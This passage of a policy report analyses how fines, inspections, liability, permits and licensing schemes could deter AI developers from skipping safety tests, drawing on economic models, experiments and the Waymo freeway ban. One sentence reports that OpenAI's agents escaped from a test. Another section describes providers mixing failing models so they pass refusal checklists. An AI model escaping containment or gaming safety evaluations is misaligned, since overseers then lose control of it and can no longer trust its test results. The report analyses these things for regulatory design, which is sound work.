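| 0.6 | €60m | 99% | 45% |
| 0.75 | €150m | over 99% | 94% |

A sanction probability of 0.6 is above the break-even level, but an industry that starts with 10% compliance would still be below 50% after ten years. Narrowly meeting the threshold is enough to preserve compliance but restores it slowly.

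Delayed fines are also less effective when developers copy successful rivals. These developers see an early launch immediately but may not see the fine for years. Until then, their situation is close to the one in the first row of the table, even if the violator eventually pays in full.

The equation treats G as fixed, but much of it depends on whether rivals also break the rule. In the middle estimate for skipping a test, €330 million of the €380 million gain was sales the developer would have lost during the delay. If every developer skips the test, none gets a head start and each saves only the €50 million in direct costs. But a developer that resumed testing while its rivals did not would fall a month behind them, so each has little reason to go first.

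Copying is a crude description of how the few leading companies behave, because they can think ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that do. In one pattern of play it analyses, the firm behind always races. The leader races until it is a certain distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until either that research or its rival catches up. A leader might therefore slow down without any fine, which can't happen in the replicator equation.

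### A regulator that can bring two cases a year

The equation so far also assumes that the probability of a sanction stays the same however many developers break the rule. A regulator with a small staff can't keep that probability constant as violations increase. Suppose ten developers each face the choice in the running example. The regulator knows who the violators are but can bring only two cases a year. It picks which violators to pursue at random and wins the full €600 million in each case.

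| Developers violating | Chance of a fine | Expected fine | Average net gain from violating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100% | €600m | −€300m |
| 3 | 67% | €400m | −€100m |
| 4 | 50% | €300m | 0 |
| 5 | 40% | €240m | €60m |
| 10 | 20% | €120m | €180m |

Deterrence holds when up to four developers violate the rules, but only barely at four. If a fifth does too, violating becomes profitable for all five, and more profitable with each additional violator.

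The industry therefore has two stable outcomes under the same law, fine and regulator's budget. If everyone complies, nobody wants to be the first to break the rules, because a single violator is certain to pay €600 million. If everyone violates, each developer has only a one-in-five chance of a fine, so none wants to start complying.

With K cases a year, the tipping point is at

K × F ÷ G

violators, provided that F is larger than G. Here it is 2 × 600 ÷ 300 = 4. To remove the bad outcome altogether, the regulator would have to be able to bring more than five cases a year, or the fine would have to exceed €1.5 billion. For the AI-only company with turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine of €1.2 billion is about 3.2 times the €380 million gain, so two cases a year could hold back about six violators. A severe fine paid late is worth only €201 million, less than the gain. The good outcome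 then disappears, and no number of cases would bring it back.

*First carrot, then stick* (Chen, Sasaki and colleagues, 2015) adds a limit of this kind to the replicator equation. In the paper's model, members of a group can pay into a common fund or free-ride, and an institution divides a fixed punishment budget equally among the free-riders. Everyone ends up free-riding if the budget is small and contributing if it is large. For budgets in between, the result depends on how many people contribute at the start.

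### Why early cases matter

An industry that has just come under a new law may have few violators, and two cases a year are then enough to keep the number low. If the regulator waits until six developers are violating the law, it needs more than three cases a year to make violation unprofitable again. If it waits until all ten are, it needs more than five. It can return to two cases a year once fewer than four violators are left. A temporary increase in enforcement can therefore have a permanent effect, but a regulator that starts late needs extra staff when it has the fewest results to justify them. The EU's AI Office has a small safety staff and could not easily double its number of cases.

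A regulator that can punish only some violators can also deter more of them by announcing whom it will pursue first. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) explains this with two people, Al and Bob. Obeying a rule costs each of them $10, breaking it carries a $15 penalty, and the authorities can punish only one person per round. If both break the rule, each expects to lose $7.50, which is less than the cost of obeying, so both break it. If the authorities announce that they will punish Al when both offend, Al obeys because he is certain to be punished otherwise. Bob would then be the only offender, so he obeys too, and the authorities punish nobody.

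A paper by Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer, whose abstract appears in Computational Legal Studies' *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), makes the general case for concentrating punishment in this way. In the example with ten developers, the regulator could publish the order in which it would penalize violators, perhaps starting with the company that has the most capable model. The first two on the list would be certain to be penalized if they violated, so they would comply. The next two would then face the same certainty and comply as well, and so on down to the tenth.

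*Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity* (Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon, 2020) proved that random audits allow both good and bad outcomes, while auditing down a list in a known order allows only the good one. But the proof assumes that everyone can comply. If a share q of a large group can't, and the authorities can pursue a share α of the group, the threat deters only the first α/q of the list. For example, if the authorities could pursue two developers in ten and three in ten broke the rule by mistake, the threat would deter about the first two thirds of the list. Such mistakes seem likely under a new law whose terms nobody has tested in court.

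When the same team had people play the game in a laboratory, a known order increased compliance, but by less than the theory predicted. Under random audits, the players did not reliably settle on the bad outcome, even though limited capacity creates a tipping point in theory.

The best field evidence comes from a district of Lima, where Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024), in *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, randomly divided 13,432 people who were late with their property taxes into two halves. The district treated one half as usual. In the other half, it ranked people by how much it expected to collect and set a firm deadline for about 400 of them at a time. If they missed it, the district would take the money from their bank accounts. As people paid, others took their places. The district seized money about 530 times in each half, but collected 9.2% more from the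 ranked half over five months, or 7.5% more after a correction for a few very large payments.

The trial shows that the same number of penalties can achieve more when the threats are concentrated. It didn't test whether Lima had two stable outcomes, and most people in the district eventually pay anyway. Taxpayers also responded strongly to legal notices that the city seldom enforced. A developer with a legal department would probably work out sooner than they did which threats the regulator wouldn't carry out.

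### A race in which safety is slower

In the examples above, a developer who breaks the rules risks only a fine. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds the risk that unsafe development ends in disaster. Two developers race over many rounds. In each round, a safe developer pays a cost c and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed s. They share a small income b each round in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish wins a large prize B, which they split if they tie. An unsafe winner loses everything if a disaster happens.

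The prize is so large that the cost and income of each round hardly matter. If d is the chance of a disaster, a developer's average winnings, as a share of the prize and adjusted for how much sooner an unsafe race ends, are:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | ½ | 0 |
| Unsafe | s(1 − d) | ½s(1 − d) |

When s = 1.5 and d = 0.6, two safe developers get 0.5 each and two unsafe ones get only 0.3 each, so both would prefer everyone being safe to everyone being unsafe. But if one is unsafe and the other is safe, the unsafe developer gets 0.6 and the safe one gets nothing.

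Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when d is above 1 − 1/s. But unsafe development still spreads when d is below 1 − 1/(3s), because it then does better on average against an equal mix of safe and unsafe rivals. When s is 1.5, unsafe development spreads even though safety is better for both developers if d is between 33% and 78%.

The range for the chance of disaster starts much lower than 33% when the speed advantage is small. For example, skipping a 30-day test in a year-long project makes the project about 1.09 times as fast, and the range then runs from 8% to 69%.

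Han and colleagues then let safe developers punish unsafe ones by slowing them down, for example by reporting them or refusing to work with them. Punishing also slows the punisher. If both lose the same amount of speed and the violator stops completely, safe development wins throughout the range. With weaker punishment, it wins in only part of the range.

They also tried giving unsafe developers a chance of losing all their earnings from a round, which is closer to a fine. This did not change the results, because a round's earnings are tiny compared with the prize. In a race of this kind, a regulator would do better to delay the violator's launch than to take some of its income. It is far from certain that AI development is such a race. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that most existing models assume the winner takes all, and that markets and institutions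 can favour cooperation instead.

In the model, both developers do better with fast, unsafe development when d is below 1 − 1/s. Punishment that hurts the punished developer a lot and the punisher little then causes over-regulation, because developers stay safe when both would gain from taking the risk. Rewards for safe developers avoid this problem but are usually no better than punishment at reducing unsafe development where it does harm. The model leaves out people who would suffer in a disaster without sharing in the prize, so what counts as over-regulation in the model includes cases where the public might want stricter rules.

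That paper contains no data, but in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a similar game online, in pairs and for money. A safe choice moved a player one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Players who made only unsafe choices and won or tied had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing their earnings, depending on their group.

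The researchers found no significant difference in how safely people played at 90% and at 60%, though they had predicted safer play at 90%. A player's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices either, but the rival's behaviour did. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks.

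This supports the idea that unsafe conduct spreads between competitors, although the researchers looked for the pattern only after their predictions had failed. The process also differs slightly from the one in the replicator equation, because the players reacted to an opponent instead of copying whoever earned the most. Nobody in the experiment could be fined, so it provides no evidence about whether a sanction above the threshold would have stopped the spread.

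### Paying private regulators to find violations

Limited capacity matters less if a government can hire others to look for violations. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) extends the race model to a market in which AI companies must hire a private regulator. The regulator can invest in good tests, which detect an unsafe company with some probability, or save the money and detect nothing. Companies see the regulator's choice before they decide how to behave.

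In the model, paying regulators a bounty for each violator they catch fails to keep development safe. Companies behave safely when they face a good regulator, but that regulator then earns no bounties, so it stops investing and the companies go back to unsafe development.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators even when they find no violations, and taking the money back if they miss one. A regulator that deters every violation then keeps its income. The payment has to be larger than the extra cost of good tests. In the simulations, unsafe behaviour became much less common but didn't disappear, because some regulators grew complacent after a period of good conduct. The government also needs its own way to find violations that regulators miss, so it can't contract out all the expertise.

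A detection rate of about 0.6 best matched society's interest. At lower rates, too many companies took risks that left them collectively worse off, while at higher rates companies avoided risks that were worth taking in the model. This rate depends on the penalty, which here slows a violator to half the speed of a safe company. A harsher penalty would lower the best rate.

A 60% detection rate would be ambitious. Ormosi estimated a rate below 20% for cartels, and Bova and colleagues say that nobody knows what rate private AI regulators could achieve. They suggest encouraging as high a rate as possible, because new technology is hard to test, and softening the penalties if the rate proves too high.

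The case for stopping at 0.6 is also weak if a disaster would hurt outsiders. Bova and colleagues use language models as an example of the danger of over-regulation, supposing a disaster risk of around 50% and a fourfold gain in speed from neglecting safety. At that speed, unsafe development is preferable in their model unless the risk is above 75%. Few people outside the industry would accept a 50% chance of disaster in exchange for faster products. When the team added large public harms to the model, over-regulation stopped being an important concern and higher detection rates became worthwhile.

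### Inspectors who follow the violations

In the example with ten developers, more violations mean less enforcement for each violator. Enforcement for each violator can instead rise if regulators put more effort into industries with more violations. Polyak and Zdyrski modelled American drug companies this way in *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (October 2026), using replicator equations for companies, inspectors and public scrutiny.

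In the model, inspecting is worthwhile only if more than about 10% of companies are violating the rules. When compliance rises above 90%, inspectors withdraw, violations become profitable again, and compliance falls until the inspectors return. In the main simulation, compliance keeps swinging between about 65% and 99%. If inspectors react to how companies behaved 18 months earlier, compliance falls as low as 55%.

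In the model, a larger fine doesn't change average compliance over a full cycle, which stays near 90% because inspecting stops being worthwhile at that level. According to its formula, doubling the fine would cut the average share of active inspectors from 32% to 19%.

Regulation can also reduce compliance in the model. Inspections create paperwork for honest companies, and its cost rises with the cube of an index of red tape. Once the index passes about 0.81, the cost of complying outweighs the combined incentives from fines, subsidies and public pressure, and compliance collapses. The index passed that level between 2018 and 2020, when Polyak and Zdyrski's measure of compliance was falling steeply.

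The match is weaker evidence for the model than it appears. Polyak and Zdyrski chose the cube themselves and fitted the model's eight constants to data from only eight years, including the years of the decline, so the threshold is not an independent prediction. Four of the constants ended up at the limits the researchers had set. The model also missed the rise in compliance between 2012 and 2018. One of its cycles lasts about a century, but the data cover only 14 years. The cycling follows from the assumption about when inspectors act, and nobody has observed a full cycle.

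Polyak and Zdyrski suggest that AI companies might likewise start treating fines as a running cost if safety testing became too burdensome. For a large developer, most of that burden is probably delay, so making the test faster would reduce the incentive to break the rules far more than making it cheaper.

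## Why can a larger fine fail to deter, and what could work instead?

Under Becker's condition, pF > G, a large enough fine deters a violation if the company can pay it and nothing else changes when the fine goes up. But a company may own less than the fine, find a legal way around the rule, or face fewer inspections because the fine is high. A very large fine can also drive out companies that meant to obey.

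### Companies that cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when people or companies can't pay all they owe for causing harm. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all they can lose. Shavell's larger example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

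For a fine, the break-even probability becomes G divided by the smaller of F and the company's assets. The small firm in the earlier tables gained €5.8 million by skipping a test and faced a maximum fine of €15 million. If it has only €3 million left, its break-even probability is 1.9, and raising the maximum fine to €150 million wouldn't change that. A start-up that will close anyway unless its next launch succeeds has even less to lose.

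The largest developers can pay any fine in the AI Act. The limit on their assets matters more when the law makes them pay for the harm they cause, because a disaster could cost more than they own. Suppose that a precaution costing €50 million cuts the chance of a €100 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. It is worth taking because it prevents €100 million of expected harm. But a developer with €30 billion in assets can lose only that much, so the precaution saves it 0.1% of €30 billion, or €30 million. The developer skips the precaution because it costs more than that.

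Shavell found that this problem is less severe if the law punishes only careless companies. In the example, a developer that took the precaution would owe nothing under this rule, even after a disaster, while one that skipped it would face an expected penalty of €60 million (0.2% of €30 billion). The precaution costs less than that, so the developer would take it. A fine for skipping a required test has the same advantage, because a developer that runs the test avoids the whole penalty.

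Governments could require developers to buy liability insurance. Shavell showed that insurance leads to proper care if insurers can see how careful a company is and set the premium accordingly. If they can't, a fully insured company has less reason to be careful than one risking its own money. Insurers would probably find an AI developer's testing hard to judge, at least at first.

Governments could also require a minimum level of assets, but this excludes some companies that ought to operate. Shavell's example is a chemical plant with expected losses of $100,000 and possible losses of several million. A $2 million requirement would keep out owners who could easily pay for the expected harm. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2005) again found that both remedies can help but have these drawbacks. Making a parent company liable for its subsidiary avoids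 these drawbacks when the parent is rich and controls what the subsidiary does.

### A fine as a price

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pick-ups. Six randomly chosen centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. The centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17, and the researchers kept counting until week 20.

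| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine at six centres) | Weeks 17–20 (no fine) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pick-ups roughly doubled at the centres with the fine and did not fall when the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents learned from the fine how a centre would respond to lateness. The contract did not mention lateness, so a parent who was often late might have feared something serious, such as losing the child's place. Once a centre announced a fine, parents had reason to believe that nothing worse would happen, and they still believed this after the fine ended.

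The fine was also small. At the time, a babysitter in Israel earned 15–20 shekels an hour, and the fine for illegal parking was 75 shekels. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine might have stopped lateness altogether. In online surveys describing similar situations, the fine reduced lateness instead of increasing it, so the effect may depend on the setting.

Nobody has tested whether fines have this effect on AI developers. California's SB 53 seems the most likely law to produce it, because a developer that once had only a vague worry about ignoring its safety framework can now read that the maximum civil penalty is $1 million. Even if some of its engineers may have treated the framework as a promise, its lawyers can now treat breaking it as an expense. The AI Act carries less of this risk because the Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model, so a developer can't assume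 that a fine is the worst outcome.

### Rules that companies can step outside

A company that finds compliance expensive can also change its product or structure so that the rule no longer applies. It picks the cheapest of three options: obeying the rule at cost G, breaking it at an expected cost of pF, or avoiding it at cost a. Suppose G is €380 million, a is €100 million and p is one third. The company breaks the rule if the fine is below €300 million and avoids it if the fine is higher. It never obeys, however large the fine, because avoiding the rule costs less than obeying it.

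*Red Teaming AI Policy* sorts the ways of avoiding the AI Act into three groups. A company can try to fall outside the Act, for example by having a person approve an AI system's output so the system no longer seems autonomous. It can claim an exemption, such as the one for scientific research. Or it can accept that the Act applies but arrange to be in a category with lighter duties.

The paper's examples of real avoidance come from other industries. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create mutations with similar results. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption. The paper found little documented avoidance of the AI Act, which was still new in 2025, so the paper's strategies for avoiding the Act are predictions.

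Avoiding the rules in these ways also looks harder for the companies that matter most. A developer selling a famous model to millions of Europeans can't plausibly call it a research project. But it could sell only weaker models and keep its strongest one in-house for research. A high fine on releasing untested models makes that more attractive, and the in-house model might still cause harm, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped from a test.

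### When a larger fine means fewer inspections

Becker treated the chance of punishment as something the authorities choose. In an inspection game, a model from game theory, the offender and the inspector respond to each other. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) sets out the standard version. Applied to AI, it has a developer that can break a rule to gain G and a regulator that can pay k to inspect. If the developer has broken the rule, an inspection always reveals it. The developer then pays a fine of F, and the regulator gains r, perhaps as good publicity or a larger budget. In this game, F is greater than G and r is greater than k.

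If the regulator always inspected, the developer would obey, and inspecting would be a waste of money. But if the regulator then stopped inspecting, the developer would always violate the rules, and inspecting would become worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is one in which the regulator inspects and the developer violates unpredictably, and neither can do better by changing how often it does so.

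Let i be the chance of an inspection and v the chance of a violation. On average, the developer gains G − iF by violating, and the regulator gains vr − k by inspecting. Both must be zero in the stable outcome, or one side would have a reason to change. This gives

i = G ÷ F and v = k ÷ r.

The fine does not appear in the formula for v. With the €300 million gain and €600 million fine from the first example, the regulator inspects half the time. If the fine doubles, the regulator inspects a quarter of the time, so the expected fine stays at €300 million. If an inspection costs €1 million and catching a violator is worth €5 million to the regulator, the developer violates 20% of the time regardless of the fine. In this model, the government can reduce violations only by making inspections cheaper or rewarding the regulator more for catching violators.

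Rauhut and Junker tested the prediction on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. In each round, two players could steal from each other, and each had an inspector who could spend points to check on them. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector spent 5 points on an inspection and earned 10 if it uncovered a theft. A thief who was caught lost 6 points in half the rounds and 25 in the other half. One of the two experiments began with the small punishment and the other with the large one.

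| Punishment | Inspections predicted | Inspections observed | Thefts predicted | Thefts observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 points | 83% | 48–64% | 50% | 54–72% |
| 25 points | 20% | 31–56% | 50% | 33–52% |

The observed ranges cover the typical rounds of both experiments. The larger punishment reduced inspections, but by much less than the theory predicts. It also reduced thefts, which the theory predicts it would not do. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, reports the same pattern, apparently from the same players, and finds that people learn slowly in this kind of game.

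The players did not follow Becker's condition closely either. With the large punishment, even a 31% chance of inspection made the expected loss 7.75 points, more than the 5 points gained from a theft, yet at least a third of players typically stole. With the small punishment, stealing brought a net gain on average, yet more than a quarter of players didn't steal. Rauhut and Junker's computer simulations came closest to the real results when about half of each decision was random.

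Developers and regulators employ people to think through these decisions, so they may behave more like the theory than students do. But a legislature can remove the problem by fixing the inspection rate in advance. With a €1.2 billion fine and a €380 million gain, inspecting one launch in three would be just enough to deter a developer from skipping the test, provided that every inspection detected a skipped test and the developer paid the full fine at once. The regulator would have to keep inspecting at that rate even after years of finding no violations.

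That may be hard to enforce. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* models an authority that sees how many offenders an inspector catches but not how hard the inspector looks. If the inspector catches no one, the authority can't tell whether everyone is obeying or the inspector isn't checking. The paper finds that a higher expected punishment can then reduce deterrence, because the authority can no longer get the inspector to monitor as closely.

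The same problem can arise in training AI models. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, trained one model to write code and another to check it. In their theory, harsher penalties for the coding model reduce the checking model's incentive to check. They therefore kept adjusting both models' rewards during training, which cut the rate of false solutions by up to 52%.

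### The case against very high fines

A regulator will sometimes fine a developer that tried to obey. It may misread the evidence, or the developer may have misunderstood a new rule. Let e be the chance of such a fine and V the profit from selling a product in Europe while obeying the law. The developer expects to earn

- V − eF if it obeys
- V + G − pF if it breaks the rule
- nothing if it keeps the product out of Europe.

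Obeying is the best choice only if the fine, F, is above G ÷ (p − e) and below V ÷ e. A fine below that range doesn't deter, and one above it makes even an honest developer leave. The table assumes that G is €100 million and p is one third.

| Chance of a mistaken fine | Smallest fine that deters | Largest fine before a product earning €500m leaves | Largest fine before a product earning €20m leaves |
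| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | €309m | €50bn | €2bn |
| 5% | €353m | €10bn | €400m |
| 10% | €429m | €5bn | €200m |

For the more profitable product, a wide range of fines would deter the developer without driving it out of the market. For the less profitable one, that range is narrow when the risk of a mistaken fine is 5%, and at 10% no fine does both. Very high fines are therefore most likely to deprive Europeans of specialised products, such as a model for a language with few speakers.

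The same fine can also discourage lawful conduct. A developer might delay a harmless feature because it resembles a banned one, or stop publishing details that a prosecutor could use. Judges may also require stronger proof before approving a fine that could close a company, so raising F can lower p.

These are good arguments for caution with new or vague rules, but weak ones for keeping penalties at their present level. Because Article 101 requires fault and proportionality, an honest mistake should draw a fine well below the maximum. In the middle estimate, the usual European fine is several times too small to deter an AI-only developer. A legislature could raise it a great deal before honest companies had much reason to leave.

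### Taking back the gain

A regulator that could measure G could confiscate it. On its own this would not deter, because some violators escape. If the regulator also imposes a fine f, the break-even probability becomes

G ÷ (G + f).

This is below 1 however large the gain. The table shows it for the AI-only developer with turnover of €40 billion, assuming the developer pays interest on the confiscated gain.

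| Violation and fine | Fine alone | Fine and confiscation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Middle gain (€380m), maximum fine | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Middle gain, severe fine paid late | 1.9 | 0.65 |
| High gain (€5.59bn), maximum fine | 4.7 | 0.82 |
| High gain, severe fine paid late | 28 | 0.97 |

Confiscation could in principle deter violations that are too profitable for any fine under Article 101 to deter, though in the high case the regulator would have to catch nearly all of them. It also penalizes honest mistakes lightly, since a developer that gained little has little to give back. But the gain is hard to prove, because most of the €380 million is a guess about sales the developer would have lost by delaying, and the developer's economists would produce a much lower guess.

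Daily penalties avoid that calculation while a violation continues, because they grow over time as the gain does, but they can't undo a head start.

### Managers and employees

Personal liability makes individuals bear the penalty instead of the company. Suppose an executive would receive a €5 million bonus for launching on time. If the probability of a sanction is one third, a personal penalty of €15 million would offset the bonus, while offsetting the company's gain would take a fine of €1.14 billion. Few people have €15 million to lose, so the penalty might have to be prison. Connor and Lande assumed that a year in prison is equivalent to a loss of $6 million for a cartel manager. At that rate, the sentence would need to be about two and a half years.

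Shavell saw criminal punishment as a way to influence people whose assets are too small for fines to work, but noted that it is costly for society. Criminal punishment also needs a clear offence, because prison is easier to justify for a dishonest test report than for a disagreement over what "adequate" testing means. A company could undo a personal fine by reimbursing the executive, unless the law forbade it, and it might have a junior employee sign the documents instead.

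Rewards for whistleblowers can raise p, the probability of a sanction. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial fraud 10–30% of what it collects in cases above $1 million. If similar rewards raised the sanction probability for a skipped test from 20% to 40%, the expected value of a €1.2 billion fine would rise from €240 million to €480 million, which exceeds the €380 million gain. Rewards would also help with the inspection game, because an engineer who saw the violation knows about it without the cost of an inspection.

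The reward depends on the fine, though. Thirty percent of SB 53's maximum fine is $300,000, and an engineer at a leading developer may own shares worth far more. A typical AI Act fine of €89 million would yield a reward of €9–27 million at the American rates.

Reports also have to reach someone outside the company. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) points out that companies have an incentive to handle misconduct internally and play it down, even when the law requires them to disclose it. The internal channel that SB 53 requires may help managers fix a problem, but it raises p only if somebody tells the authorities.

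### Damages for the disaster that didn't happen

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed using lawsuits to make developers pay for catastrophic risks. After a catastrophe, the developer might be bankrupt and the courts might not be working, so Weil would have courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that reveal the same kind of danger. These damages go beyond the victim's loss, and the amount would reflect the catastrophe that the developer risked.

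Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing €1 trillion in harm and a 10% chance of a related accident that causes €50 million in harm. The expected harm from the catastrophe is €1 billion. Because the smaller accident happens only one time in ten, a court that used it to charge the developer for that expected harm would have to add €10 billion to the €50 million in damages.

Damages of this kind raise F for the most dangerous conduct but not for harmless conduct. They also use the developer's knowledge of its own model, because a company that expects to pay for a risk has a reason to find out how large it is. Unlike a fine for breaking a specific rule, they don't require legislators to know in advance which tests developers should run.

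The proposal depends on a smaller accident happening first. Some catastrophes might give no such warning, and a developer that skips a test and gets lucky pays nothing. Courts would have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, and a tenfold error would change the award tenfold. American courts would also have to allow much larger punitive awards. The Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation are likely to be constitutional, and the award in the example is 200 times the compensation. A developer with €2 billion in assets would be deterred no more by the €10 billion than by €2 billion, so the proposal needs compulsory insurance or something like it.

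### Making compliance cheaper, or making it a condition of sale

Governments can also reduce G. In the middle estimate, if they paid the test's whole €50 million cost, the developer would still gain €330 million by avoiding the delay. Providing enough qualified testers to finish in ten days instead of 30 would do more, because it would cut lost sales to €110 million and G to €160 million. At the maximum fine, the break-even probability would then fall from 0.32 to 0.13. Public contracts open only to tested models would also help if they were worth enough. But rewards would also go to developers that would have run the test anyway.

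A law could instead forbid a developer to sell a model until a regulator has seen the test results and approved it. A launch is public, so the regulator would almost certainly detect an unapproved one and could stop it before the developer earned much. Skipping the test would therefore delay the launch. The developer could then cheat only by submitting false or selective results, and the law would still need investigators and penalties for that.

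Approval costs more than the test if the regulator is slow. A further wait of 60 days would cost the €40 billion developer about €660 million in sales, by the earlier estimate. The regulator would also need a standard for refusing approval. Shavell argued that safety regulation generally works even against companies that could never pay for the harm, but only as well as the regulator can design the rules. A requirement that applies only to sales would also not cover models that developers use themselves.

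### California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving

California already requires a company to hold one permit to test self-driving cars with a driver, another to test them without one, and a third, the deployment permit, to offer rides to the public. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can restrict or suspend a permit when something goes wrong. In 2026 it extended this power to cases where cars enter an area closed for an emergency, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Cruise, once a rival of Waymo, lost both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to the California State Assembly.

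On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a driver filmed a Waymo trying to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's DMV banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the ban applies to both its deployment and driverless testing permits.

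Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections and restrictions. Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the Route 101 incident and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company had already halted freeway rides in California once that year.

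The ban came six days after the construction-zone incident, while the Irish fine against Google came about eight years after the first complaints over its location data. The DMV did not have to work out what Waymo had gained. The ban costs Waymo more for each day it fails to satisfy the regulator, and those losses start without waiting for an appeal to end. The ban is also narrow, since it stops only the activity that went wrong and leaves Waymo its permits.

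An AI regulator with similar powers could suspend one feature, such as an agent's ability to act on other people's computers, while the rest of the product stayed on sale. This would work only for models that run on the developer's servers, because nobody can recall a model that the public has downloaded.

Waymo's violations were also unusually easy for the DMV to detect because they happened in front of other drivers. A missing safety test is harder to detect because bystanders have nothing to see or film. A quick ban can also be a mistake. If Waymo's cars have fewer accidents than human drivers, keeping them off the freeway makes some passengers less safe. It is too early to know whether the restriction has improved Waymo's driving.

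### Rules that lead unsafe providers to stay out

A permit system still leaves the regulator to decide who deserves a permit. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, asked when a regulator could instead set terms that only compliant providers would want to accept. In their scheme, a provider pays a fee C to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on how its model performs on test data. No licence is worth more than R. The rules work if

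- a non-compliant provider expects every available licence to be worth no more than C
- a compliant provider can find at least one that it expects to be worth more than C.

Non-compliant providers then lose money by entering, so they stay out without anybody having to catch them.

The simplest licence rewards a provider for passing a test and gives it nothing for failing. Suppose an unsafe model would pass by luck 5% of the time and a safe one 90%. If the licence is worth €40 billion, a provider with an unsafe model can expect €2 billion on average, so an upfront fee of €2 billion is enough to keep it out. A provider with a safe model can expect €36 billion, so it still enters. It has a 10% chance of failing and losing both its fee and its market, which is a good reason to invest in more accurate tests.

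Singh and colleagues proved that such a scheme exists only if the set of non-compliant results is closed and convex. Closed means roughly that a result on the boundary counts as non-compliant. Convex means that any random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant. If the set isn't convex, a provider can combine non-compliant models into a mixture that passes.

A checklist usually fails this condition. Suppose a model must refuse at least 70% of dangerous requests about hacking and at least 70% of those about biology. One model refuses 95% of the hacking requests and 50% of the biology requests, and another refuses 50% and 95%, so both fail. But a provider that sends each request to one of the two at random, with equal probability, refuses 72.5% of both kinds and passes without improving either model.

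The regulator could close this gap by treating every mixture of failing models as a failure. But it would then also reject a single compliant model that refuses 72.5% of both kinds of request, because its results look the same as a mixture's. Or it could set one threshold for a weighted average of the two scores, but then a model that is dangerous in biology could pass by being very cautious about hacking.

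In one of the paper's experiments, a provider that mixed three prohibited patterns of results won a licence from a regulator that checked only for each pattern separately, but could not when the regulator also prohibited mixtures. In another, models had to tell land birds from water birds in photographs. With a fee of 15 and a maximum licence value of 250, a model trained to do well on birds in unusual surroundings earned the maximum, while one that often relied on the background never earned back its fee.

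Evidence from bird photographs may not apply to catastrophic risks. The scheme needs test data that show whether a model complies, and a dangerous behaviour that occurs once in ten million conversations may never appear in them. It also assumes that a provider responds rationally to its expected earnings and that its outcome doesn't depend on its rivals. A developer that wrongly believes its model is safe would pay the fee and enter.
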